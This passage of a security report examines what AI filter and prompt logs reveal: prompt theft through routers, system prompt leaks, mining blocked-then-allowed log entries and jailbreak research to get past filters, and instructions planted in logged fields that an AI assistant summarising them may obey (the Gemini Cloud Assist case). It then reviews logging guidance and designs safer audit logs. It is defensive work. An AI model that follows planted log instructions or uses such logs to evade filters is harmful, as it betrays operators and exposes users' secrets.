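Someone using one of them, a computer in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to servers as the administrator. The same computer then tested several of the AWS keys. One of these keys had reached the marketplace through a separate router, a service that passes requests on as OpenRouter does. The router had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, but its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred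 systems that it couldn't identify.

The French case is the clearest evidence that an ordinary prompt log can lead to an attempted break-in. The logging worked as intended and the seller was allowed to read the log, but the customers may not have known that the seller was handling their prompts.

Another study found 17 routers that touched the researchers' planted AWS keys and one that emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key they had supplied, according to Coin Insider. In a separate test, the researchers used leaked OpenAI keys and poorly secured decoy services to see what traffic the routers would send. They collected 2.1 billion tokens and found 99 credentials in 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, or about one for every four or five sessions. In 401 of the sessions, the agent could act without asking for approval. People who use unfamiliar routers may be less careful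 than most, so credentials could well be less common in other users' sessions.

#### Prompts marked for zero retention

Some of the stolen requests used a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. The setting can't stop a thief who copies requests as they arrive, because the provider has to receive a prompt to answer it.

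The planted links showed that companies without a thief on their systems also handled flagged prompts in unexpected ways. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds, so the settings gave no visible protection. The program that opened these links also visited links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies hosting the lab's models, so at least the links in those prompts had reached the lab.

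A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a password, because a program may open every link in a prompt while handling the request, perhaps to fetch a page the user mentions, and keep nothing. Later visits are better evidence of storage. One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after the only request that contained it, so it must have kept the link, though perhaps not the rest of the prompt.

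In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But they needed only the full link, which they could also have found in a crawler's list of visited pages. Either way, part of the prompt had survived for 24 days.

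A routing error can send prompts to a company that the customer didn't choose, without any theft. ENTER.CO reports that such an error caused the provider Novita to send some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. Each endpoint gives access to one model at one provider. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting the researchers' method for its own tests.

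ENTER.CO names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. The three removed providers may not be the three that suffered break-ins, because Novita described a routing error.

#### Secrets inside encrypted blocks

A log can also contain credentials that people can't read directly. Some AI services return a model's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's program sends back with the next request. If the model reasoned about a password, the block may contain it.

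In August 2026, the OECD added *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) to its database of AI incidents. According to this entry, researchers used weaker models to extract reasoning, passwords and keys from encrypted blocks produced by services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reportedly recovered thousands of private items from public logs. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable. If the summary is accurate, encrypting part of a log entry gives little protection when someone who can read the log can get a model to reveal the contents.

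### The operator's system prompt

If a log stores the full input to the model, as Bedrock's invocation logs do, it can include the operator's system prompt with every request. Anyone who reads the sample entry learns that the office will close and that the assistant may promise refunds of up to 200 euros. A customer who knew the refund limit could ask for exactly 200 euros.

An attacker who reads the logs can also compare versions of the system prompt. If a new sentence about gift cards appears on 3 April, someone probably found a way to misuse gift cards shortly before. The March entries may show how, and another company with a similar assistant may not have fixed the problem yet.

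An attacker can often get a system prompt without a log. In February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu persuaded Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. Microsoft later confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine. Because a chatbot may misquote its instructions or invent some, an attacker can be certain of them only with a log. The log also lets the attacker avoid extraction attempts that an operator might notice.

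There is little evidence that leaking system prompts through logs causes serious harm. Competitors can copy a leaked system prompt, and journalists can use it to embarrass the company, but neither requires access to logs. The links and keys in the Dragos experiment couldn't show whether anyone had copied a system prompt. The risk is much greater if the operator has put a password in the system prompt, because every logged request then contains the password.

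### Prompts marked blocked or allowed

An attacker who wants to get past a filter may find in the log that someone else has already done it. Suppose the phishing filter recorded these four entries from one account:

| Time | Message | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | First draft | 0.84 | BLOCK |
| 09:05 | Second draft | 0.78 | BLOCK |
| 09:11 | Third draft | 0.73 | BLOCK |
| 09:14 | Fourth draft | 0.66 | ALLOW |

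Someone who reads the log can copy the fourth draft without sending any messages or training a copy model. They can also compare it with the third to see which change probably made it work. Deleting the scores would barely help, because the reader could learn the same thing from the text, the order and the actions.

Finding such a series in a large log takes some care, because most allowed prompts are harmless. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the filter blocks 950 of the attacks and nothing else. The 50 missed attacks are among 99,050 allowed entries, or about one in 2,000. The reader could instead look only at entries that the filter allowed within ten minutes of blocking a prompt from the same account. If there are 300 of these and 40 are attacks, the reader checks seven or eight entries for each attack found.

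Many of these entries would come from honest users. The sender of the staff-training request may reword it until it passes, and a reader who copied the result would have a harmless training email. Passing the filter also doesn't show that a message fooled anyone. If auditors mark the attacks that the filter missed, the reader can go straight to those entries, but they show the weaknesses that the operator is most likely to have fixed.

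The best evidence that old prompts help with new attacks comes from *WildTeaming* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. The researchers searched public collections of real chatbot conversations for tactics users had tried. They found about 5,700 distinct groups of tactics and combined them into new attacks. By their measure, these were up to 4.6 times more diverse and successful than attacks from earlier methods. They published the work to help developers train safer models, but someone with a private log could search it in much the same way.

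Jailbreaks can stay useful for months. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreak prompts from public websites and identified five that worked about 95% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 they tested. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Newer models may not have the same weaknesses, and a prompt that works on a model doesn't necessarily get past a separate filter.

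Neither study used a filter's own record of what it had blocked and allowed. Such a record should help an attacker more than unlabelled conversations would, because the attacker could concentrate on prompts that passed. This is an inference from how filters work and from the jailbreak research. There is no documented criminal case of an attacker using such a record or using recorded scores.

### Instructions planted in a log

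An attacker can also exploit a log by writing to it. Most systems record some text that outsiders choose, such as a prompt, a username or the address of a requested page. If an AI assistant later summarises the log, this text becomes part of the assistant's input. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as one stretch of text, so it may follow a sentence in the material as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

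In September 2025, the security company Tenable reported a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant that helps Google Cloud customers understand their systems. Google Cloud can log requests to a customer's public web services, including a field that identifies the visitor's browser. The visitor controls that field, so Tenable's researchers wrote instructions in it. When a customer asked the assistant to explain the log entry, it followed the instructions. In Tenable's demonstration, the explanation included a link that could have led to a fake login page.

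Tenable also warned that planted instructions might make the assistant look up details of the customer's systems and put them in a link's address. The attacker would receive the details if the customer clicked the link. In response, Google stopped displaying clickable links in the assistant's log summaries and added further protection against planted instructions.

Removing the links blocks the easiest way to deceive the customer or get data out, but a sentence planted in the log could still lead the assistant to describe an attack as routine maintenance or leave an entry out of its summary.

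A related problem with logs predates AI assistants. In December 2021, researchers disclosed that Log4j, a widely used logging program, treated certain expressions in the text it recorded as commands. An attacker could run code on a server by getting such an expression into its log. Log4j's developers fixed this by removing the feature that acted on the expressions. The makers of a language model can't remove the equivalent feature, because the model has to interpret the text to summarise it.

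An AI filter's log is an especially easy place to plant instructions, because it can store whole prompts from strangers. Blocking a prompt keeps it from the chatbot, but the filter still writes it to the log, where an analyst's AI assistant may read it. That assistant often has more access than the chatbot. If it can search the whole log, planted instructions might cause it to repeat another customer's password to someone who shouldn't see it.

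The attacker can't be sure that anyone will ask an assistant about the entry, or that the assistant will obey. They can improve the odds by sending the same text many times, which takes little effort. If they try to hide an attack from the summary, an analyst may still catch them by counting the blocked prompts with an ordinary database query. Instructions in the prompts don't affect this query, because it only counts values in the action field.

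## What security guidance says to keep out of logs

Security guidance warned against logging secrets long before AI filters had logs. MITRE's *CWE-532*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, dates from 2006 and covers any product that writes sensitive information to a log file. MITRE warns that a log often gives attackers a second, less protected route to the same information. For example, a company may let three people into its payroll system but let every on-call engineer search a log that contains the payroll password. MITRE tells developers not to log secrets and to consider how sensitive each item is, but leaves them to decide what else is sensitive.

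### What OWASP excludes, and why

OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet*, a short guide for developers, has a much longer list of items that they should usually remove, mask, hash or encrypt before logging. OWASP doesn't give a reason for each item, but most of the reasons are clear from what a log reader could do with the data.

**Passwords and access tokens.** An access token is a string that a program presents in place of a password. The UK Home Office warns its developers in *Securing application logging* that someone with a user's token or an application's secrets can impersonate users and gain extra privileges.

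A website gives the browser a **session identifier** after login, and anyone who presents it can often act as that user until the session ends. OWASP suggests logging a hash of the identifier instead. Investigators can still see which requests belong together, because the same identifier always produces the same hash.

**Encryption keys and connection strings.** An encryption key can decrypt everything encrypted with it, possibly including other fields in the log. A connection string tells a program how to reach a database and often contains a username and password. OWASP lists connection strings both among the items to exclude and among the items that help investigators but may need special treatment. A developer could satisfy both entries by logging the database's address without the password.

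**Payment data.** Attackers can use bank and card details to commit fraud. A company that logs unencrypted card numbers may also break the card industry's security rules.

OWASP says to keep sensitive personal data out of logs, such as health information, government identifiers and data about vulnerable people. The Home Office notes that people with access to a log platform may have no legal right to see such data. OWASP lists names, phone numbers and email addresses separately, as data that may need special treatment. In the prompt about the payroll system, Maria Lopez's illness is sensitive personal data, while her name falls in the second group.

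**Commercially sensitive information.** OWASP notes that competitors, journalists and activists may find logs valuable, for instance to estimate a company's revenue. The planned office closure in the system prompt is also commercially sensitive.

Logs should not contain data classified above the level their store is approved to hold. A store approved only for ordinary internal records probably has administrators who are not cleared to read secret records and backups that are not protected well enough to hold them.

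OWASP also lists source code, data that is illegal to collect, and data that a user has refused to share.

The same guide asks developers to record when and where each event happened, who caused it and what it was. Its optional extras include the body of the web request, which for a chatbot normally contains the prompt. A developer who logs request bodies could therefore record every category above without intending to. The Home Office specifically warns against accidentally logging sensitive information as part of "arbitrary transmitted data", and a prompt is an example of such data.

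### Never record, mask, hash or encrypt

The Cheat Sheet lets developers choose how to treat excluded items, but OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of testable requirements, is stricter about some of them. Version 4, quoted in OWASP's *Log Content*, bars credentials and payment details from logs completely and allows session tokens only as an irreversible hash. This rule applies at all three of the standard's security levels.

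OWASP announced version 5.0 in May 2025, in the talk *Introducing the 5.0 release of the ASVS* (2025). The new logging chapter, OWASP's *V16*, is more flexible. It requires applications to consider how much protection each kind of data needs, and gives credentials and payment details as examples of data that might have to stay out of logs. Session tokens can be logged if they are hashed or masked. The requirement now starts at the second level instead of the first.

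CERT's *FIO13-J. Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary*, a rule for Java programmers, sorts information into four groups. Programs may log access times freely. They may log some other information if only particular administrators can read the file. They may log card numbers only in encrypted form, and they may not log passwords at all.

| Guidance | Passwords | Card numbers | Session identifiers |
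|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Cheat Sheet | Remove, mask, hash or encrypt | Remove, mask, hash or encrypt | Remove, mask, hash or encrypt; hash suggested |
| OWASP, ASVS 4 | Never | Never | Irreversible hash only |
| OWASP, ASVS 5.0 | May be barred | May be barred | Hash or mask |
| CERT | Never | Encrypted only | Not mentioned |

Hashing protects only data that is hard to guess. A session identifier made of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. A US social security number has nine digits, so a computer that hashes a million guesses a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. If an attacker knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, six digits remain to guess, and the card's check digit reduces the possibilities from a million to 100,000. ASVS 4 therefore sensibly allowed hashing for session tokens but not for card numbers. An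 even earlier edition, quoted in OWASP's *8.7 Events that include untrusted data will not be executed*, also barred hashes, presumably of passwords.

Masking removes part of a value, so how much it protects depends on what is left. Anyone with the key can recover an encrypted value in full, so encryption suits a card number that an investigator may need to read later. It doesn't suit a password, because nobody investigating a break-in should need to read one.

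#### The dispute over IP addresses

OWASP advises developers, where possible, to log every failed attempt to get past an access control and to include the user's identity and source address in every log entry. CERT, by contrast, treats usernames, email addresses and IP addresses as sensitive. In one of its examples, a server logs a visitor's IP address after a security error, and CERT's corrected version removes that log entry. MITRE's *MID-084*, a recommendation for makers of electronic devices, is closer to OWASP's advice. MITRE would record that a user tried to sign in from a given IP address, but not the password they entered.

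The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CERT's example assumes that the log is outside the trust boundary, meaning that its readers aren't entitled to the information. If only investigators can read the log, CERT's second group would allow the address. If the address is removed altogether, an investigator can no longer tell that forty failed logins came from one machine.

#### Leaving data out or removing it later

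A guide for Python programmers from OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, compares two ways to keep secrets out of logs. Its example is a login program that asks for a username, a password and the name of the user's favourite pet. One method sends everything to the logging system and relies on a filter to redact the secrets. OpenSSF prefers the other method, which never sends the secrets, because the programmer decides how to classify each value when the program collects it.

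This works well for a login form, where the password always arrives in the same field. It is much harder with prompts, because a password may appear anywhere in the text and the developer can't know in advance where. An operator who logs prompts has to redact them afterwards, and the redaction will miss things. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts contain a password and the redaction program catches 95% of those passwords, 50 remain in the log.

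Automated code analysis doesn't solve this either, because a tool can find the line in a chatbot's code that logs the prompt but can't predict what users will type. MITRE rates such analysis as highly effective against this weakness, since a tool can trace data from where it enters a program to where the program logs it. CERT, however, marks violations of its rule as something tools can't reliably detect.

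NIST's 2006 guide to log management also warns that logs may capture passwords and the content of emails. It treats this mainly as a reason to protect the logs.

### Where thresholds, scores, weights and embeddings fit

The Cheat Sheet, the ASVS 5.0 logging chapter, CWE-532 and the CERT rule don't mention filter thresholds, feature weights or embeddings, and none of them excludes model scores from logs. An operator can apply this guidance to these fields only by arguing from its existing categories, so the matches below are inferences.

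The guidance that best fits a **threshold** is an example in CWE-532. A program fails to read a bank account from a database and writes the failed query to its log. The query contains the names of a table and its columns, which MITRE says could make other attacks easier, such as inserting commands into a later query. Like those names, a threshold of 0.70 isn't a secret that lets someone log in, but an attacker who knows it can work out how far a message's score has to fall. The older ASVS edition could also cover thresholds, because it bars logging any data that the organisation has judged sensitive in its own risk assessment. The category "commercially sensitive information" fits less well, because OWASP's examples of what logs reveal to outsiders are revenues and employee performance, which have little to do with evading a filter.

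**Feature weights** resemble source code, which the Cheat Sheet says to keep out of logs. If a programmer had typed s = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c into the phishing filter, the weights would be source code. Weights that the filter learned from data and keeps in a separate file determine the score in the same way. The contributions in the sample entry belong in the same category, although they reveal a little less.

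The case for excluding **scores** is weaker, because the Cheat Sheet suggests recording them. Its optional fields include the system's confidence in detecting an event, given as "low, medium, high or a numeric value", and OWASP expresses no preference between words and numbers. A developer following the guide could therefore log 0.79 instead of "high", which would give every log reader the numeric score.

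An **embedding** should be treated like the text it came from. If the prompt mentions an illness, its embedding is health data in another form. ASVS 4 requires hashes to be irreversible, and embeddings of short texts often fail that test. The argument is weaker for embeddings of long documents.

### Guidance written for AI systems

OWASP deliberately left AI out of ASVS 5.0. SoftwareMill's *What's new in ASVS 5.0* quotes the standard's creators as saying that AI deserved its own standard. The result is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which covers AI systems from data collection to retirement.

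The most relevant requirement in OWASP's *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a partly Japanese version of the chapter on logging, is for the tester to verify that the system logs security details of each interaction but does not log the prompt or response by default. The suggested details include the time, user, session, model version, a hash of the input, the version of the system prompt, the confidence score and the safety filter's decision. If the operator does choose to log text, another requirement is that the system automatically redact or mask personal data, credentials and proprietary information before writing the entry.

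The chapter is numbered 13, but according to LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the released standard has only 12 chapters. So this version probably predates the release, and the final wording may differ.

#### What the AISVS defaults stop

Leaving out the text would have kept the payroll password and Maria Lopez's illness out of the log. It also makes old entries much less useful for training a copy model, because the attacker has scores but no inputs to pair them with. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but an attacker can use it to check a guess at the exact wording. That may work for a short, common prompt like "write a poem", but a long prompt is too hard to guess.

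The defaults don't stop an attacker who can send messages and read the log. This attacker already knows what they typed, so they only need to find their own entries and read the scores. On the toy filter, four messages would still reveal all the weights. The AISVS requirement also doesn't specify how precise the confidence score should be, so either an exact number or a broad range satisfies that part of it.

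In some cases, replacing the prompt text with a hash hurts auditors more than attackers. Nobody can tell from the sample entry that the sender asked for a staff-training email. If the sender complains and supplies the prompt, the operator can hash it, confirm that it matches the entry and run it through the recorded model version again. But a missing comma would change the hash completely. For the same reason, an analyst couldn't tell from the hashes that forty prompts were nearly identical, and would have to notice the series from its timing and falling scores, which is one practical reason to keep the scores.

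#### OpenTelemetry's default for prompts

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI likewise say that monitoring libraries should not capture system prompts, user messages or model answers unless the operator opts in. An operator who needs the text can also keep it in a separate store and put only a reference to it in the monitoring record. The conventions give example embedding lengths for a field that records only the length.

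A default like this covers only what the library records. If the application's own code writes every request to a file, the prompt still ends up in a log.

#### OWASP's advice on model outputs

OWASP's AI Exchange recommends rounding or hiding a model's confidence values. OWASP's 2025 list of major risks for language-model applications recommends something similar for the probabilities in a model's responses. The list also names embedding inversion as a threat, mainly in connection with databases that a model searches for information. Applying either document to logs is a modest inference.

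The same list advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or put credentials in one. Following this advice reduces the harm if the prompt appears in a log. The AISVS approach of logging only the prompt's version is still safer, and takes less space than repeating the prompt in every entry.

### The guidance applied to the sample entry

In the table below, "record openly" means anyone with ordinary access to the company's log store can read the field, and "restrict" means only a smaller group can, such as auditors and incident responders. The last row adds the system prompt, which appears in the second sample entry.

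Omitting the threshold achieves little if the log still shows exact scores and actions, so the table replaces the score with a coarse band such as "high". The three contributions add up to the exact score, so they need to be restricted, even though an auditor may want them to explain a disputed decision. An auditor can still look up the threshold from the model version, as long as the company assigns a new version number whenever it changes the threshold.

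| Field | Verdict | Source or inference |
|---|---|---|
| time | Record openly | CERT counts access times as safe to log. |
| request_id | Record openly | OWASP recommends an identifier that links related events. Inference: it must not also work as a session identifier. |
| account_id | Restrict | OWASP wants the user's identity in the log, while CERT treats usernames as sensitive. Restricting access is an inference from both. |
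| prompt | Omit by default; otherwise transform and restrict | OWASP's AI standard leaves the text out by default and requires redaction of sensitive data in any text that is logged. |
| embedding | Omit | Inference: an attacker may recover the prompt from it. |
| score | Transform into a score band | OWASP accepts either a range or a number. Preferring the range is an inference from the research on evasion. |
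| threshold | Omit | Inference from MITRE's example of a logged database query. |
| contributions | Restrict | Inference: they reveal how the filter works and add up to the exact score. |
| model_version | Record openly | OWASP's AI standard includes it. |
| action | Record openly | OWASP's AI standard includes the filter's decision. |
| system_prompt | Transform into a version number | OWASP's AI standard records the version. |

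## Designing an audit log that reveals less and still supports an audit

Every field in the phishing filter's sample entry is useful to someone. An investigator needs the account, an engineer needs the model version, and a customer who complains about a refusal needs the company to know what they typed. To decide what to leave out, the company has to know how much detail these people need and how much the law requires.

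### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from high-risk systems. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. A company that uses AI to score job applicants would probably have to keep logs, while the company with the phishing filter probably wouldn't.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, as it read in April 2026, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people monitor the system in use and notice when it becomes risky or changes substantially. The article doesn't mention prompts, scores or thresholds.

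The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who checked the results. The list does not include match scores or inputs that matched nobody.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the retention rule, under which a provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system made by someone else.

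These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

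The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company it supervises to retain any data needed to check compliance. A company that deletes old entries automatically therefore needs a way to pause the deletion.

### What data protection law limits

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Under the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and an organisation may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires.

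The fields a log entry needs depend on who will use it and why. An engineer needs only the time and the action to count how many messages the filter blocked each day. But a reviewer has to see the prompt to answer a complaint from a user who asked for a staff-training email. Occasional complaints like this are a weak justification for showing every field to every engineer for a year.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, not full text, so a company could probably keep a short entry for six months and delete the prompt sooner, as long as people can still trace what the system did. Tracing a credit decision may well require the applicant's data too. The GDPR also supports some record-keeping, because organisations must be able to show that they comply with it.

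### What investigators and abuse teams want

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models, because monitoring them can help detect attacks. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list 14 kinds of threat to applications built on language models and suggest what the operator should record for each. They argue that no amount of testing or filtering will stop every attack, so investigators need records that let them trace an incident back to its cause. Their position paper does not test how many attacks the proposed records would reveal.

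Zhang and colleagues would catch someone probing a filter by looking for near-duplicates of refused requests, small edits between successive prompts, and safety scores that fall during a conversation. They also want operators to record "near-miss" events, in which a user's request volume repeatedly approaches a quota without exceeding it. A log reader could learn the quota from such records, but not the filter's threshold. A list of messages that scored just below the threshold would be far more useful to an attacker.

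An operator could run many of these checks when a prompt arrives and keep only the result. The last column below is inferred from how each check works.

| Warning sign | Data the check uses | Result to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of refused requests | Text or embeddings of recent prompts | Number of near-duplicates |
| Falling safety score | Scores from one conversation | Number of consecutive falls |
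| Invisible characters in the text | Raw prompt | Number of invisible characters |
| Volume just below a quota | Times of requests | Number of days near the quota |

An analyst could use counts of near-identical prompts to spot an account that sent forty of them, without reading any. But the operator can only run checks that someone has already thought of. If researchers describe a new attack in June, an operator who kept only counts can't search May's prompts for it, which is a good reason to keep the raw text for at least a few weeks.

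Zhang and colleagues recognise that logs can leak sensitive data. In one of their examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly but logs the customer's full card details in plain text.

### A summary log and a restricted log

An operator can split each entry between a summary log that many people can search and a restricted log for auditors and incident responders. The sample entry might become:

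```
SUMMARY LOG
time              2026-03-02T10:14:07Z
request_id        r-58213
account           k-3f9a
filter_config     phish-filter-3.2-c14
score_band        high
action            BLOCK

RESTRICTED LOG
request_id        r-58213
account_id        a-1907
contributions     0.45, 0.18, 0.16
near_duplicates   0
prompt_ref        p-90c2
```

The request ID links the two halves. The value k-3f9a is a keyed hash of the account ID, c14 identifies the filter's settings, and p-90c2 points to the encrypted prompt in a third store.

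An on-call engineer, a monitoring vendor or an AI agent with access to the summary log can see that the filter blocked a message, but not what the message contained or how to change it to get past the filter. The split doesn't stop an intruder who takes over an auditor's account. The application should split each entry itself, because if it sends the whole entry to a collector to be split, whoever runs the collector can read everything.

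Auditors need extra time to request access and match up the halves. That delay could matter during a break-in, so the operator needs an emergency procedure for opening the restricted log.

#### Settings in a separate store

The entry no longer contains the threshold of 0.70. An auditor finds it by looking up c14 in a separate settings store. Someone who steals only the summary log would have to estimate the threshold another way, such as by probing.

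This works only if the operator keeps old settings and assigns a new version number after every change. If an engineer moves the threshold to 0.65 but leaves the version at c14, the auditor will check later decisions against the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring approval and a change record for each change to the configuration or system prompt, which would help prevent this mistake.

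A serial number is a safer name for a settings file than a plain hash, which some systems use so that any change produces a new name. If a log reader has an older copy of the file and only a two-decimal threshold left to guess, they could hash about a hundred variants and see which one matches the new name.

#### Score bands

ATLAS suggests giving users less precise outputs, so that attackers learn less from each query. The same reasoning applies to scores in a log. Suppose the summary log records scores in bands 0.25 wide, and an attacker who can read it lowers the similarity of the blocked message step by step:

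| Similarity | Exact score | Band | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.790 | 0.75–1.00 | BLOCK |
| 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.75–1.00 | BLOCK |
| 0.81 | 0.745 | 0.50–0.75 | BLOCK |
| 0.71 | 0.695 | 0.50–0.75 | ALLOW |

The first change lowers the score by 0.025. An attacker could calculate the weight of similarity from that drop if the log recorded exact scores, but the banded log still shows the same band.

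By the third row, the message's score has dropped below the edge at 0.75. The attacker can use this edge as a yes/no signal, just as with rounded scores. The edge's position also helps the attacker. The filter blocked a message in the 0.50–0.75 band, so the score must lie between 0.70, the threshold, and 0.75, and the attacker can tell that they are getting close to passing the filter.

The operator can fix this by putting a band edge exactly at the threshold. The band and the action then change together, so the band reveals nothing there beyond what the action already does. The labels should be words, because a label like "0.70–1.00" would reveal the threshold. In the summary log above, "high" covers every blocked message, and the lower bands divide the allowed ones.

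An auditor who sees only "high" can't tell that the score was just 0.09 above the threshold, and has to get the contributions from the restricted log. The summary also doesn't show a slow fall from 0.98 to 0.72 over forty messages, so the operator should count such falls as they happen.

### Protecting the text

An operator can store prompts separately and log only a reference to each one, which keeps the prompts out of the copies of the log that engineers export and vendors receive. The reference should be a random value, since a plain hash of the prompt would let a reader of the log test guesses at the prompt's wording. The prompt store must check the permissions of everyone who presents a reference. Moving the prompts doesn't by itself make them safe, as the leak from Together AI's private repository showed. An auditor may also follow a reference and find that the operator has deleted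 the prompt.

Redaction protects people even if someone steals the prompt store. The sample prompt could become "Write an urgent email from our bank asking [PERSON] to confirm her password. It is for staff training." An auditor can still see why the refusal may have been a mistake. But the filter might give the redacted text a different score, so the auditor can't use it to recompute the original decision.

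Zhang and colleagues propose measuring redaction coverage, the share of fields labelled as sensitive that the system masks before storage. A sudden drop would show that the masking had broken. A high figure is less informative because it leaves out secrets the system never labelled, so a system that fails to label one password in twenty can still have 100% coverage.

#### Encrypting each field

An operator can encrypt each field under a different key, so that an auditor can read the prompt but a billing clerk can read only the account. As with encrypted embeddings, this protects a stolen backup but not entries that an intruder can decrypt through the operator's own program. Analysts also can't run an ordinary text search across encrypted prompts.

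Field encryption also helps with deletion. If each customer's prompts are encrypted with a separate key, the operator can destroy that key and make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies in old backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect text that someone already decrypted and pasted into a spreadsheet. Losing a key by accident also destroys evidence.

### Plain and keyed hashes

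Hashing lets investigators see that two entries concern the same person without seeing who it is. But an attacker can recover a nine-digit identity number from a plain hash with at most a billion guesses, which a computer can make in minutes. Adding a random value to each number before hashing doesn't help if the log also contains that value, because the attacker can include it in each guess.

A keyed hash, usually HMAC, combines the number with a secret key before hashing. A reader without the key can't calculate the hash of a guess, so they can't check the guess against the log. They could try to guess the key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

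If the key leaks, the attacker again needs only a billion guesses. Changing the key protects new entries but not the ones the attacker has already copied. Using a new key each month limits a leak to that month's entries but makes it harder to follow one account from month to month. The key should sit in a separate service that returns hashes but never releases the key.

Someone who can use the product and read its log may be able to test a guess about a hashed value without the key. Suppose the log replaces each identity number in a prompt with its keyed hash. A reader who suspects that an entry is about a particular person can send a message containing that person's number, find the new entry and compare the two hashes. Testing one number takes a single message, though testing a billion would be slow and conspicuous. Using a different key for each customer prevents readers from comparing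 hashes across accounts, but it also prevents investigators from linking accounts unless the key service does it for them.

Under the GDPR, a keyed hash is pseudonymised data, which is still personal data to an operator who holds the key.

### Deleting entries and watching who reads them

Short retention limits how much history a thief can take. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a day stores 300,000 if it keeps them for 30 days and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. Short retention doesn't help against a thief who copies live traffic.

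Deleting records early causes problems when a complaint or an investigation comes late. If a customer disputes a refusal after 45 days, nobody can look up the deleted prompt. If an intruder broke in 90 days ago, the records that show how may be gone. The operator can avoid some of these problems by setting different retention periods, for example 30 days for prompts and a year for the summary log and the access records. The operator can also exempt entries involved in an open dispute from deletion.

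Those records of access should show who searched the log, when, and what they opened. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators look for unusual patterns, such as an employee who repeatedly inspects the records of certain users. The access records don't stop anyone from reading the log, and they can't show what happens to an exported copy. They are most useful after a leak like DeepSeek's, when the operator needs to know whether anyone copied the data.

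The access log needs protection too. If an employee searches the prompts for "Maria Lopez", the access log records her name. An intruder could also use the log to see which entries investigators are looking at.

#### Detecting changes to the log

Access rules do little against an administrator who alters an entry to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes visible. For entry number i, the system calculates

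```
c_i = H(entry_i, r_i)
h_i = H(h_(i-1), c_i)
```

where H is a hash function and r_i is a long random number stored with the entry. Each link h_i depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 20, its link and every later one no longer match.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later links. The operator therefore has to send the latest link regularly to someone independent, such as an outside auditor. If this happens once a day, an administrator can still rewrite that day's entries before the link goes out. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, and it doesn't stop people reading the log.

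The random number lets the operator delete entries without breaking the chain. When entry 20 expires, the operator deletes the entry and r_20 but keeps c_20, so an auditor can still check every link. Without r_20, nobody can use c_20 to test a guess at the deleted text. If the chain hashed the entries alone, an attacker could still test guesses at short entries after they were deleted.

### Recomputing a decision

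An auditor can do more than read what the filter recorded. If the operator has kept the original input in encrypted form and the exact version of the filter, the auditor can run the decision again:

1. Find the request in the summary log, and note the filter version, band and action.
2. Decrypt the prompt, and use the hash chain to check that nobody has changed it.
3. Run the prompt through phish-filter-3.2 with settings c14.
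4. Compare the new result with the recorded one.

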